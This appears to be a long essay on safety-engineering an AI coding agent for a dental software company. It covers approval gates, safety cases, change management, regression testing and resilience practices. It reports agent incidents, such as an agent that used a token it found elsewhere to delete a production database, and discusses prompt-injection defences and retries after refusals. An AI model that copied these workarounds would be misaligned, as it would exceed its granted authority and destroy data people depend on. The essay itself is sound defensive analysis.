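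Wu and colleagues tested approval with and without a report on effects. They used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, and 102 safe twins with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the approver had the full conversation but no report, harm fell to 17.6 per cent, but the approver blocked the command in 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. With the report, 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 1.0 per cent of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode, under which 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but they used models from other companies as both agent and classifier, so that figure doesn't describe Anthropic's product.

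The median delay was only about three seconds per decision. The bigger drawback is that a realistic preview of a migration would need a recent copy of the company's production database, because Caper can undo only what happens inside its container and the database is on a remote server. That copy would be another set of patient records to protect. The tests included no attacker who knew about the preview and delayed the harm until the real run. Caper's approver was also a language model, so the experiment didn't test whether tired people read previews more carefully than commands.

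In line with the Strasbourg recommendations, an approval request should show the mode, the database and the size of the change in plain units. "Production, drops 1 column, 4,100 notes, last copy 02:10" is harder to misread than a file path. When the mode changes, the developer should have to acknowledge a message saying so, especially if the system made the change. This extra information adds clutter, and crews in Woods and Sarter's studies generally overlooked their mistakes even with the data on display. It is safer to make the most dangerous commands behave the same way in every mode. *Metis* does some of this by applying certain path and secret checks before ordinary permission rules, so that an old permission can't override them. Such fixed checks will annoy developers who switch modes to avoid interruptions.

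**Time to intervene.** A delay helps only if it is longer than the time someone needs to notice a problem, understand it and act. If the agent schedules a deletion at six on Friday evening and the developer returns at nine on Monday, 63 hours pass before she can notice anything. If she needs another half hour to work out what the agent was doing, a one-day delay is useless and a three-day delay is adequate. Delays also require extra storage and slow the work, and some deletions shouldn't wait, such as removing an exposed copy of patient records. To reduce the storage and slowdown, the company could let the agent prepare irreversible steps overnight but run them only in working hours.

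The developer also needs practice to make use of that time. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control a plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator. Similarly, the company's developer might write and apply one migration a month herself on staging, and occasionally take over a half-finished session from the agent. This practice will look like wasted time in months when nothing goes wrong.

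## Approving a system and managing changes to it

Once the dental software company has its controls in place, somebody has to decide whether the agent may work on the live service. That decision applies to one specific combination of model, harness, tools and credentials. Most of these will change within a few months, so the company also needs a way to tell when its approval no longer holds.

### A safety case for the maintenance agent

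In industries such as railways, nuclear power and offshore oil, approval often rests on a document called a safety case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. Whoever writes the case states a claim, defines its terms, records the assumptions, and breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the safety claim covers only routine use as described in the user's guide.

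A short safety case for the maintenance agent could begin with the claim that the agent, in the set-up recorded on 1 October, is acceptably safe for maintaining the booking service. "Acceptably safe" here means that no single bad command can permanently destroy customer records and that somebody checks converted appointments before the practices rely on them. The test results below are invented.

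| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can change production only through the migration tool | The developer tried 15 forbidden commands from the agent's session, and the database refused them all | No other copy of the production password is within the agent's reach |
| 2. The tool drops data only when a current copy exists or the developer approves | It stopped 20 test migrations for which the copy was missing or old | The tool identifies the database correctly |
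| 3. The agent can't delete the copy | An attempted deletion failed, and a full restoration succeeded | The hosting firm keeps the backups under a separate password |
| 4. Faulty migrations are rare, and the developer catches them in a trial run | 6 of 300 test migrations contained errors, and she caught all 6 | The model, the prompt and the type of work stay the same |

The argument connecting the rows is that a bad command can reach production only through the migration tool, which drops data only with approval or when a copy exists that the agent can't delete. Row 4 covers migrations that write wrong values without dropping any data. A complete case would also cover mismatches between the code and the database, and leaks.

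Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge such a case. A reviewer can rebut a claim with evidence that it is false, such as a production password found in an old log file, or undercut it by questioning whether the evidence given supports it. Row 4 can be undercut, because catching 6 errors out of 6 is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with missing up to 39 per cent of them.

### Confirmation bias

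Leveson examined safety cases critically in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She states her main objection most bluntly in her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, where she argues that people can always find an argument, and some evidence, that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that supports this conclusion, which psychologists call confirmation bias. For example, the developer who wrote the table above would count 15 refused commands as evidence and might never search the server for a second password.

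Both sides of this debate cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson reports that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins quotes the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, who called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" but concluded that a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft. If he was right, the fault lay with the people who prepared the case, and the method could have worked.

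*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case so rigorously. Wilkinson argues that fixed rules are no better, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, because she gave no source. He helped to develop the British offshore regime, so he isn't neutral. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject the criticism that developers only write them at the end of a project, but they too regard the risk of bias as credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

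Hawkins's remedy is for developers to stop after each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. In the pump example, the list of hazards contained low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. This search added allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which had occurred with earlier pumps. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test how well developers find flaws in their own arguments. More broadly, Leveson finds almost no evidence that safety cases are effective, and Wilkinson agrees that rigorous studies are scarce, partly because major accidents are rare.

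No regulator will read the dental software company's safety case, so the company could ask a colleague who didn't write it to spend an afternoon trying to disprove each row. That would probably help more than asking the developer to be open-minded. Even a biased safety case is still useful as a record of the assumptions behind the approval, which people can check when something changes.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid propose updating a safety case in two phases. In the damage phase, engineers mark the assumption or piece of evidence that a change has called into question and follow the links to every claim that depends on it. In the recovery phase, they repair the argument and then check whether the repair has damaged anything else. A change in how people behave can also undermine a safety case. For example, British trains sound a buzzer when the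 driver passes a signal at danger, and the original safety case may assume that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption fails even though the equipment hasn't changed.

### The pipe at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works near Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. About two months earlier, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed the reactor, and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The pipe had two bends and was narrower than the openings it connected. It had flexible bellows at each end and scaffolding underneath. Nobody calculated how the pressure would act on a bent pipe. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and the post of works engineer was vacant. The official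 inquiry concluded that the pipe gave way and released a cloud of vapour, which ignited.

Management of change is the procedure by which a company reviews a change to an approved system for safety before it takes effect. In the United States it became a legal duty for plants handling dangerous chemicals in 1992, through OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. Paragraph (l) of the current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before any such change, the employer must consider:

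- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes it requires to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process, and update the written safety information and procedures. At Flixborough, answering the first question alone would have required someone to calculate the forces on the pipe.

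Some personnel changes also need review. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when companies must review such changes. The dental software company should likewise reconsider its approval if the developer who supervises the agent leaves. The company also needs to follow its written procedures. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that many major accidents happen after a change, and that companies don't always follow their procedures.

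### Can a new model be a replacement in kind?

The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can therefore replace a worn valve with another of the same specification without a review, but the pipe at Flixborough would have needed one under this rule.

A new model version is not a replacement in kind, even though it accepts the same requests as the old one and usually has better test scores. The exemption from review works for valves because their specifications list pressure, temperature, material and dimensions, and engineers know from long experience that safety depends on these properties. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that runs an agent. The dental software company could specify that the model must not attempt destructive commands on production, but it couldn't check this on a data sheet.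 It would have to test the model in its own set-up, and that testing is most of the review that the exemption is meant to avoid.

The exemption for replacements in kind is more plausible when the model's job is narrow. Suppose a model only sorts support messages into five categories, a program rejects any other output, and a wrong category delays a customer by an hour. An acceptable error rate on the company's own messages is then close to a complete specification, and a new model that meets it is arguably a replacement in kind. Moving an unchanged model to another server is also arguably a replacement in kind, provided the supplier runs it the same way.

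The company should always review a new model version for an agent with a shell. The first three rows of the safety case don't mention the model, which gives the company some freedom to replace it, but the first row assumes that no other password is within reach. If the old model never looked for one, the company may not know whether that assumption is true, and a more persistent model could find one. The review must be quick, because newer models are sometimes safer, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 was in the rebuilt accidents, and suppliers eventually withdraw old ones.

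Safeguards also behave differently with different models. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two published defences, CaMeL and Progent, with five models, without adjusting either defence to the model. The table shows the results for agents working with files, where the attacks are harmful requests from the user.

| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | Progent |
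|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 3% | 87% | 50% | 37% |
| GLM-5 | 57% | 20% | 9% | 83% | 63% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94% | 26% | 9% | 80% | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 77% | 83% | 9% | 87% | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94% | 91% | 3% | 90% | 67% | 30% |

Without a defence, 33 of the 35 attacks succeeded against both Kimi and DeepSeek. With CaMeL, 9 succeeded against Kimi and 32 against DeepSeek. A company that had approved CaMeL based on its tests with Kimi would have lost nearly all its protection by switching to DeepSeek. Progent remained effective against attacks with every model, but its effect on harmless tasks varied. GLM-5 still completed 70 per cent of them, while DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 90 to 30 per cent.

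These figures are limited because each percentage comes from only 30 or 35 tasks, and Li and colleagues adapted both defences themselves while promoting their own system, which searches for a suitable harness for each model. CaMeL is also designed mainly to stop instructions hidden in data, not harmful users. The harnesses that Li and colleagues' system produced suggest why protection may not carry over from one model to another. The harness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly relied on reminders and on a second copy of the model to judge risky actions. The harness for GLM-5, which obeyed hidden instructions more often, added fixed filters for dangerous commands, hidden folders and secret files. Putting a weaker model into Sonnet's harness would also weaken the judge, since the judge is a copy of the same model. Li and colleagues' comparisons don't include such a swap, so this is an inference from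 the design.

### Three changes to the maintenance agent

The table takes three likely changes through the procedure. The new tool would email practices to warn them about maintenance.

| | New model version | New harness version or prompt | New email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions it may break | The measured rate of faulty migrations; no other password within reach | Every risky command reaches the gate; standing instructions survive compaction | The agent can't send records outside the company |
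| What to re-analyse | Scenarios that begin with the model's choices | Feedback and modes in the control structure | Each new command, alone and combined with existing tools |
| What to re-test | Sample migrations, forbidden commands and rebuilt accidents | Every enforced rule, and sessions long enough to trigger compaction | Hidden instructions in files, and private data in drafts |
| How to stage it | Staging first, then small bug fixes, then migrations | One developer's sessions first | Drafts only, then one friendly practice |
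| How to reverse it | Select the old version and restore the old memory file | Reinstall the old version with its settings | Revoke the tool's password |

Suppose the supplier will withdraw the current model in 60 days. The withdrawal is the reason for the change, the change is permanent, and the managing director has to authorise it. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the damage is greatest in row 4, because all 300 test migrations used the old model. Switching back to the old model won't undo migrations that the new one has applied, and the new model's notes in the memory file will mislead the old one if they're wrong. The old model won't be available after day 60, so the staged trial has to start well before then.

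A harness update can change which commands reach the gate, as Anthropic's new default mode did in August 2026. Enforced rules are easy to re-test. A program should give the same answer every time, so one attempt by each route will usually show whether a rule still works. A prompt edit needs more runs because its effect depends on the model. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions, and a new instruction in the system prompt to write shorter messages. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a drop of about 3 per cent.

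The email tool is harmless by itself, but an agent that can also query the database could use it to send out patient records. Adding it to ten existing tools creates ten new pairs to consider. Li and colleagues found such a pair in their financial tests. The agent was allowed to sell an asset and to pay an outside account, but doing both could drain the customer's money. Their first rule caught the sale followed by the payment but missed the reverse order. Revoking the email tool's password prevents further messages but can't recall those already sent, so the agent should only write drafts until the developer has read many of them.

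It's best to make these changes one at a time. If the company replaces the model and the prompt in the same week and the agent gets worse, the company will have to test the combinations to find out why.

### The price of a regression test

A regression test checks whether a new version does worse than the old one at something the old one could do. Suppose the current model gets 2 per cent of test migrations wrong and the company wants to know whether a new version gets 4 per cent wrong. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

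n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, meaning that two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the test will miss a real doubling one time in five. For 2 and 4 per cent, n is about 1,140.

| Change in the failure rate | Runs per version |
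|---|---|
| From 2% to 10% | 135 |
| From 2% to 6% | 370 |
| From 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| From 2% to 3% | 3,820 |

If a run costs 50 cents and takes five minutes, testing both versions for a doubling costs $1,140 and takes 190 hours, or 19 hours with ten runs at once. Most of the expense is in preparing enough different tasks for the runs to count as independent. Relying on real work instead would be slower. At 30 sessions a day, the company would need 38 days to collect 1,140 sessions with the new version, and any failures would affect its customers.

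Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. The analyst then compares only the tasks on which one version failed and the other didn't. In the best case, where the new version fails on every task that the old one failed plus another 2 per cent, about 400 tasks are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number at all. Models vary from run to run even on the same task, so the number needed will lie somewhere in between. Li and colleagues compared their harnesses with undefended agents in this way. They counted 385 attacks that succeeded only without the harness and 11 that succeeded only with it, so a safeguard can also introduce new failures.

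A small company can afford about 135 runs per version for each update, which will probably reveal a model that has become much worse. It can't afford enough runs to detect every small decline, so the safety case shouldn't depend on detecting them. If the rate of faulty migrations doubles unnoticed, the developer has twice as many errors to catch in her trial run, and the only evidence in row 4 that she can catch them is six earlier catches.

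### What makes a release gate effective

A release gate is a check that a new version must pass before the company starts to use it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review that draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, recommends deciding by running the agent's work, since the fact that an agent submitted work is little evidence that the work is good. In one set of trials, a model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44 per cent of the tasks, according to an outside check.

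She also points out that repeated trials can measure either the chance that a model succeeds at least once or the chance that it succeeds every time, so the tester should choose the measure whose failures resemble those in real use. A model that succeeds 98 per cent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure suits a developer who can pick the best of five drafts, while the second is more relevant to migrations, where a single bad attempt can cause damage.

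A test result should apply only to the exact version, checking program and environment that produced it. In Jarmak's scheme, repairing a failed candidate creates a new candidate, and the old verdict stays on record. Permission also grows separately for each type of action, so success at fixing bugs doesn't count as evidence that the agent can be trusted with migrations.

A review can also record a rejection without stopping the release. Jarmak calls such a review advisory, because an effective gate must be able to stop a release. The dental software company could test its gate by submitting a version with an empty approval list and seeing whether anything stops it. Jarmak acknowledges that her search wasn't exhaustive and that the strength of the evidence varies by topic, so these recommendations reflect good engineering practice more than measured effects.

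### Changes that arrive without notice

Management of change depends on people proposing changes before they make them, and a company that rents a model can't count on that. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults in how it served Claude, which had overlapped during August and early September. In one, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests, but a routine change to the distribution of traffic raised it to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The model's name and version had not changed, so a customer who reviewed only new versions would have missed the fault. Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline in quality that users were reporting.

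The company can reduce its exposure by requesting a fixed model version, turning off automatic updates to the harness, and logging every version number it receives. None of this would have revealed the serving faults, so the company also needs a small test that runs every night on the same tasks. With 20 runs a night and a large enough baseline from before the change, the test would detect a rise in failures from 2 to 10 per cent within about a week, but a rise to 4 per cent would take 57 nights. The test has to send its requests by the same route as the agent's real work, or it may reach servers that the fault doesn't affect.

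The company should also decide in advance what it will do when the nightly test results look bad. The simplest response is to suspend the agent's access to the migration tool but let it keep making code changes that the developer reviews. This disrupts little work if the alarm is false, and the company can do it before the supplier has acknowledged a problem.

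## Preparing for what the analysis missed: resilience engineering and Safety-II

The dental software company can suspend its agent when the nightly test goes badly, but that helps only with problems the test can detect. An analyst will always overlook some hazards, and suppliers, attackers and customers will create new ones. Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations cope with events that nobody planned for. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it continues to perform as required.

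### Learning from work that goes well

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the usual approach to safety Safety-I and his alternative Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) explains the difference for hospitals. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, so managers look for failures and remove the causes or put up barriers. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, they examine that failure and learn nothing from the other 9,999 cases. Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so managers also study how work usually succeeds.

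The argument for Safety-II depends on a gap between work as procedure writers imagine it and work as people do it. A hospital could tell its emergency doctors to follow a guideline of fifty or more pages for every headache, but doctors who obeyed would have almost no time to treat anyone. Staff cope by adjusting their work to the time, people and information they have. These adjustments are approximate, and occasionally several combine badly. Hollnagel (2017) therefore attributes both safe everyday work and things going wrong to variable performance.

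The dental software company probably has such a gap too. The developer is supposed to read every approval request, and the agent is supposed to try every migration on staging first, but she may skim requests that seem to concern only test files, and the agent may skip staging for small changes. Someone who read only accident reports would not learn about these habits.

### The four abilities and graceful extensibility

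Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. *Resilience times four* (2015), a review of a book he co-edited, lists them as responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. A company can be good at one and bad at another. If it restores its database within minutes but never asks why the database needed restoring, it will probably have to restore it again.

David Woods, who studied automation surprises with Sarter, focuses more on what happens at a system's limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when a disturbance exceeds what it can handle. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to extend that capacity when a surprise challenges the system's boundaries. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that, during a completely new kind of failure, this means the operators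 work out what to do on the spot and change the system so that it works again.

Woods (2019) stresses that the capacity to cope with a surprise has to exist beforehand. It can also run out, which he calls saturation. Suppose the developer can closely supervise two sessions and a library update breaks five at once. The company will cope only if somebody else already knows how to stop a session and has permission to do it.

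### Leveson's objections, and some answers

Nancy Leveson edited a 2006 book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, but she rejects Safety-II. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, wrote that Hollnagel's Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds standard engineering practice to a comparison that Hollnagel drew up. In shortened form, it looks like this:

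| | Safety-I, according to Hollnagel | Safety-II | Standard practice, according to Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety means | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | No unacceptable losses |
| Managers act | When something happens or a risk is unacceptable | Continuously, by anticipating events | In advance, by preventing hazards |
| Investigators look for | Failures and malfunctions | How the work usually succeeds | A chain of failures and its root cause |
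| People are | Mainly a liability | A source of flexibility | Expected to respond flexibly to hazards |
| Variation in performance is | Harmful | Inevitable and useful | A concern only outside safe boundaries |

Leveson denies that purely reactive safety work has ever been normal. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an infection. She also finds "going right" too vague to guide an engineer, because the chemical plant in her example could meet its daily quota while polluting.

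She doubts that success teaches people much. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. People who skip a step and see no harm conclude that skipping it is safe, which contributes to the drift that Rasmussen described.

Leveson's most useful objection for a designer is that people can adapt only if the system's design lets them. They must be able to see that a hazard exists, get accurate information while they can still prevent the loss, and have some way to intervene. When a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the highly trained operators lost their instruments and the power they needed to control the plant. Leveson therefore defines resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unplanned happens.

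Hollnagel and colleagues wrote before these criticisms, but they had already addressed some of them. They call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and accept that familiar methods suit most adverse events. Safety-I as they define it includes looking for hazards in advance, so it isn't purely reactive. They also name a method for anticipating events, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), although Leveson claims that the Safety-II literature mentions none. Analysts who use FRAM describe how each function in a job can vary and how the variations could combine.

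Leveson herself, in her column, also describes ordinary investigators as looking for a chain of failures with a root cause, which is roughly what Hollnagel complains about. One of her cases supports him too. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This type of operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. Her usual practice had worked many times and failed when the conditions changed, so an investigator would need to know that practice to understand the accident.

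*It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018), a commentary on patient safety, argues that poor practice in the name of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss it. That seems a fair reading of much of the dispute, but the two sides also disagree about constraints. Hollnagel and colleagues deny that managers can achieve safety by constraining normal work, because the variation that leads to failures also produces successes. Leveson answers that a constraint is sometimes right, such as a locked cockpit door. However, a Germanwings copilot used that lock to keep his captain out and then crashed the aircraft.

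Leveson's argument is stronger for agents. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, denying agents a single command on one database stopped the loss of original records, and narrower permissions did little harm to simple tasks. Some of a model's variation also happens without any change in circumstances, unlike that of a doctor who shortens a guideline because the waiting room is crowded. A model may run a migration correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday under identical conditions. Hollnagel's view is more persuasive for work that nobody can specify in advance, such as diagnosing a strange fault.

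### The same ability in a rescue and an accident

Agents also improvise when they meet an obstacle. When Wu and colleagues' agent was blocked from running a migration script that also dropped tables, it made a backup and ran only the legitimate part. When the PocketOS agent's credentials didn't match, it used a token it had found elsewhere and deleted the production database. A model that gave up at the first obstacle would not have deleted the PocketOS data, but it would also have left the legitimate migration unfinished.

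A supervisor who sees only "blocked, trying another way" can't tell whether the agent's workaround will solve the problem or cause an accident. Before the next command runs, she needs to know whose authority it uses, what it can reach, whether anyone can undo it, and which untested assumptions it depends on. At PocketOS, the source of the token would have been enough reason to stop. A harness could hold any command that uses a credential the company didn't issue for the task, although it might miss a token inside a script. Assumptions are harder to check because the agent may not state them or may state them wrongly.

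### An agent that diagnoses database incidents

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes Claude Code's work on eight database incidents over ten days. The database belonged to a system that sends marketing messages for a large technology company. Pinto worked at the company and directed the agent himself. He compared the agent's transcripts with the code history, which recorded each fix and each later correction.

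The agent could read all the code and run tests in development, but in production it had incomplete logs and limited access to the servers, and a person had to run its database queries. A second developer had to approve every change.

Five of the eight incidents depended on several processes using the database at once, and the agent's first diagnosis or fix was wrong in each. Most of these five involved locks, which stop one process from changing data that another is using. The agent resolved two of the other three incidents at the first attempt, and in the third its first fix removed only the symptom.

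| Incident | What the agent couldn't see | Its reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| A job timed out waiting for a locked row | Which process held the lock | None identified |
| A lock failed to release | The live state of the locks | A first guess that the code contradicted |
| Messages went out too slowly | Live figures for throughput | Six wrong explanations before it checked a limit in the settings |
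| One process deleted rows that another was updating | Which environment it was working in | Fixing on an older, unrelated problem |
| Two processes blocked each other (a deadlock) | The full deadlock report | Misunderstanding what a rollback undoes |

Seven of the eight incidents ended with a lasting fix, and in the other the team postponed the full repair. The team shipped 22 fix commits (recorded code changes) across all eight. Each wrong fix took about twelve minutes to release before anyone could see its effect on live traffic.

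Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. However, the agent also made a reasoning error in four of the five difficult incidents, and in those four it could have reached the evidence against its wrong guess. Five access gaps and four reasoning errors are weak evidence for ranking one above the other. Pinto also classified the incidents alone and had no comparison with better access or a different model. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79 per cent of the calls and Claude Opus about 17 per cent, so a stronger model might have avoided some errors. The software itself may have been unusually fragile, because its developers had built the first version with an AI agent on Replit.

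Two of these incidents show how hard it is to judge improvisation. When the agent couldn't see which process held a lock, it wrote a small probe to list the locks and shipped it to production. Pinto doesn't report whether the probe led to the eventual fix, but it was a sensible way to get evidence. In the deadlock incident, the application's log had cut off the report that would have identified the processes involved. The agent couldn't remove the cause, so it added code to cancel the failed attempt and try again. It wrote in a code comment that cancelling would discard only one step's work, but cancelling also discarded earlier unsaved work and caused a new error.

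The agent was working around missing information in both cases. A reviewer could tell that a probe that lists locks only reads data, but she could not judge the retry without knowing what else was unsaved. A test that forced a deadlock while other work was unsaved would have exposed the error before release.

These incidents suggest that an agent is useful in an emergency but shouldn't be in charge of it. According to Pinto, the team caught the false starts only because a person knew enough about simultaneous database activity to question the agent. The dental software company could have the agent propose explanations while the developer restores the service. Pinto recommends giving the agent read-only access to the state of the locks, and using a recorder to save full reports of conflicts that disappear within moments. But even a list of running queries can contain patients' names, so the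 company would have to restrict this access too. The easiest of his measures to adopt is a written record of each explanation the agent has ruled out and the evidence against it.

### Practising the four abilities

There is no evidence that Safety-II methods make agents safer. Hollnagel and colleagues argue from hospital work and report no trial, and Pinto studied incidents, not the effects of a safety programme. Wang and colleagues and Kaya and colleagues measured how hazards and permissions affect harm, but neither group compared teams that review successful sessions with teams that don't. The company would therefore be borrowing these practices from other industries by analogy. They take little enough effort to be worth trying, and recovery drills have the firmest basis because they directly test an ability the company needs.

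| Ability | Practice | Measure | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | A recovery drill every two months | Time until the practices could book again, and the number of bookings lost | Preparing for an announced date, or restoring a small database |
| Monitor | A count of near misses, retries after refusals and new permissions | Events per 100 sessions, and the current list of permissions | Approving commands in advance so that refusals stop |
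| Learn | A weekly review of five ordinary sessions | Differences found between written procedure and actual work, and what the company changed | Choosing short, tidy sessions |
| Anticipate | A rehearsal of an unlikely event every quarter | Missing information or powers found and fixed | Rehearsing events the company already handles well |

**Respond.** Suppose that, as a drill, a colleague deletes a copy of the production database on a separate server at 15:00. The developer notices after 50 minutes, takes 20 to find the backup password, 45 to restore the data, and 35 to check the records and accounts. The recovery time is two and a half hours, although the restore took only 45 minutes. If the last backup finished at 02:10, a real deletion would also have lost the company almost 13 hours of bookings. To make the recovery time harder to manipulate, the colleague should not announce the day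 of the drill, and should stop the clock only when she can find ten bookings that she noted the day before. Somebody other than the developer should do every second drill.

**Monitor.** A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't, such as a destructive command that the migration tool refused. At 30 sessions a day and two near misses per 100 sessions, the company should expect about 18 in 30 days. A count of 36 would justify an investigation, but 22 would be within normal variation. Retries after a refusal matter more than the refusal because the agent may be trying to get around a control.

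The company has to read these counts together. If the developer lets more commands run without approval, refusals will fall just as the agent gains authority, and a chart of refusals alone will look like an improvement. Leveson describes industries that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Staff hid minor events, so nobody investigated them, and serious accidents increased as a result. The company should encourage reports of near misses and never set a target for reducing them. Instructing the model to avoid refusals would be a similar mistake, because the model might then choose actions that the gate doesn't check.

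**Learn.** Hollnagel and colleagues advise choosing events to study by frequency rather than severity. The reviewer should pick sessions at random and read the tool calls, because the agent's summary may omit the interesting parts. She should ask where the work departed from the written procedure, and what would have happened if one fact had been different. Asking the second question guards against the false confidence that worries Leveson. In Salomon and colleagues' case, for example, it would have exposed the hazard behind the two harmless table deletions.

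Reviewing five sessions a week at 20 minutes each takes 100 minutes. This review will reveal common habits but few rare dangers, because something that happens in 1 per cent of sessions has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a given week's sample.

**Anticipate.** In a rehearsal, somebody describes an event, such as the model supplier suspending the company's account halfway through a migration. The staff then explain how they would notice, what information they would have in time, and what they could do, which covers Leveson's three conditions. They should sometimes rehearse without the developer. If the managing director can't suspend the migration tool in her absence, the company has found a limit it can fix before an emergency. Letting one of the dental practices choose the event would prevent the staff from picking an easy one. Staff could still inflate their results by fixing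 trivial gaps, so each rehearsal should begin by testing the most important fix from the last one.
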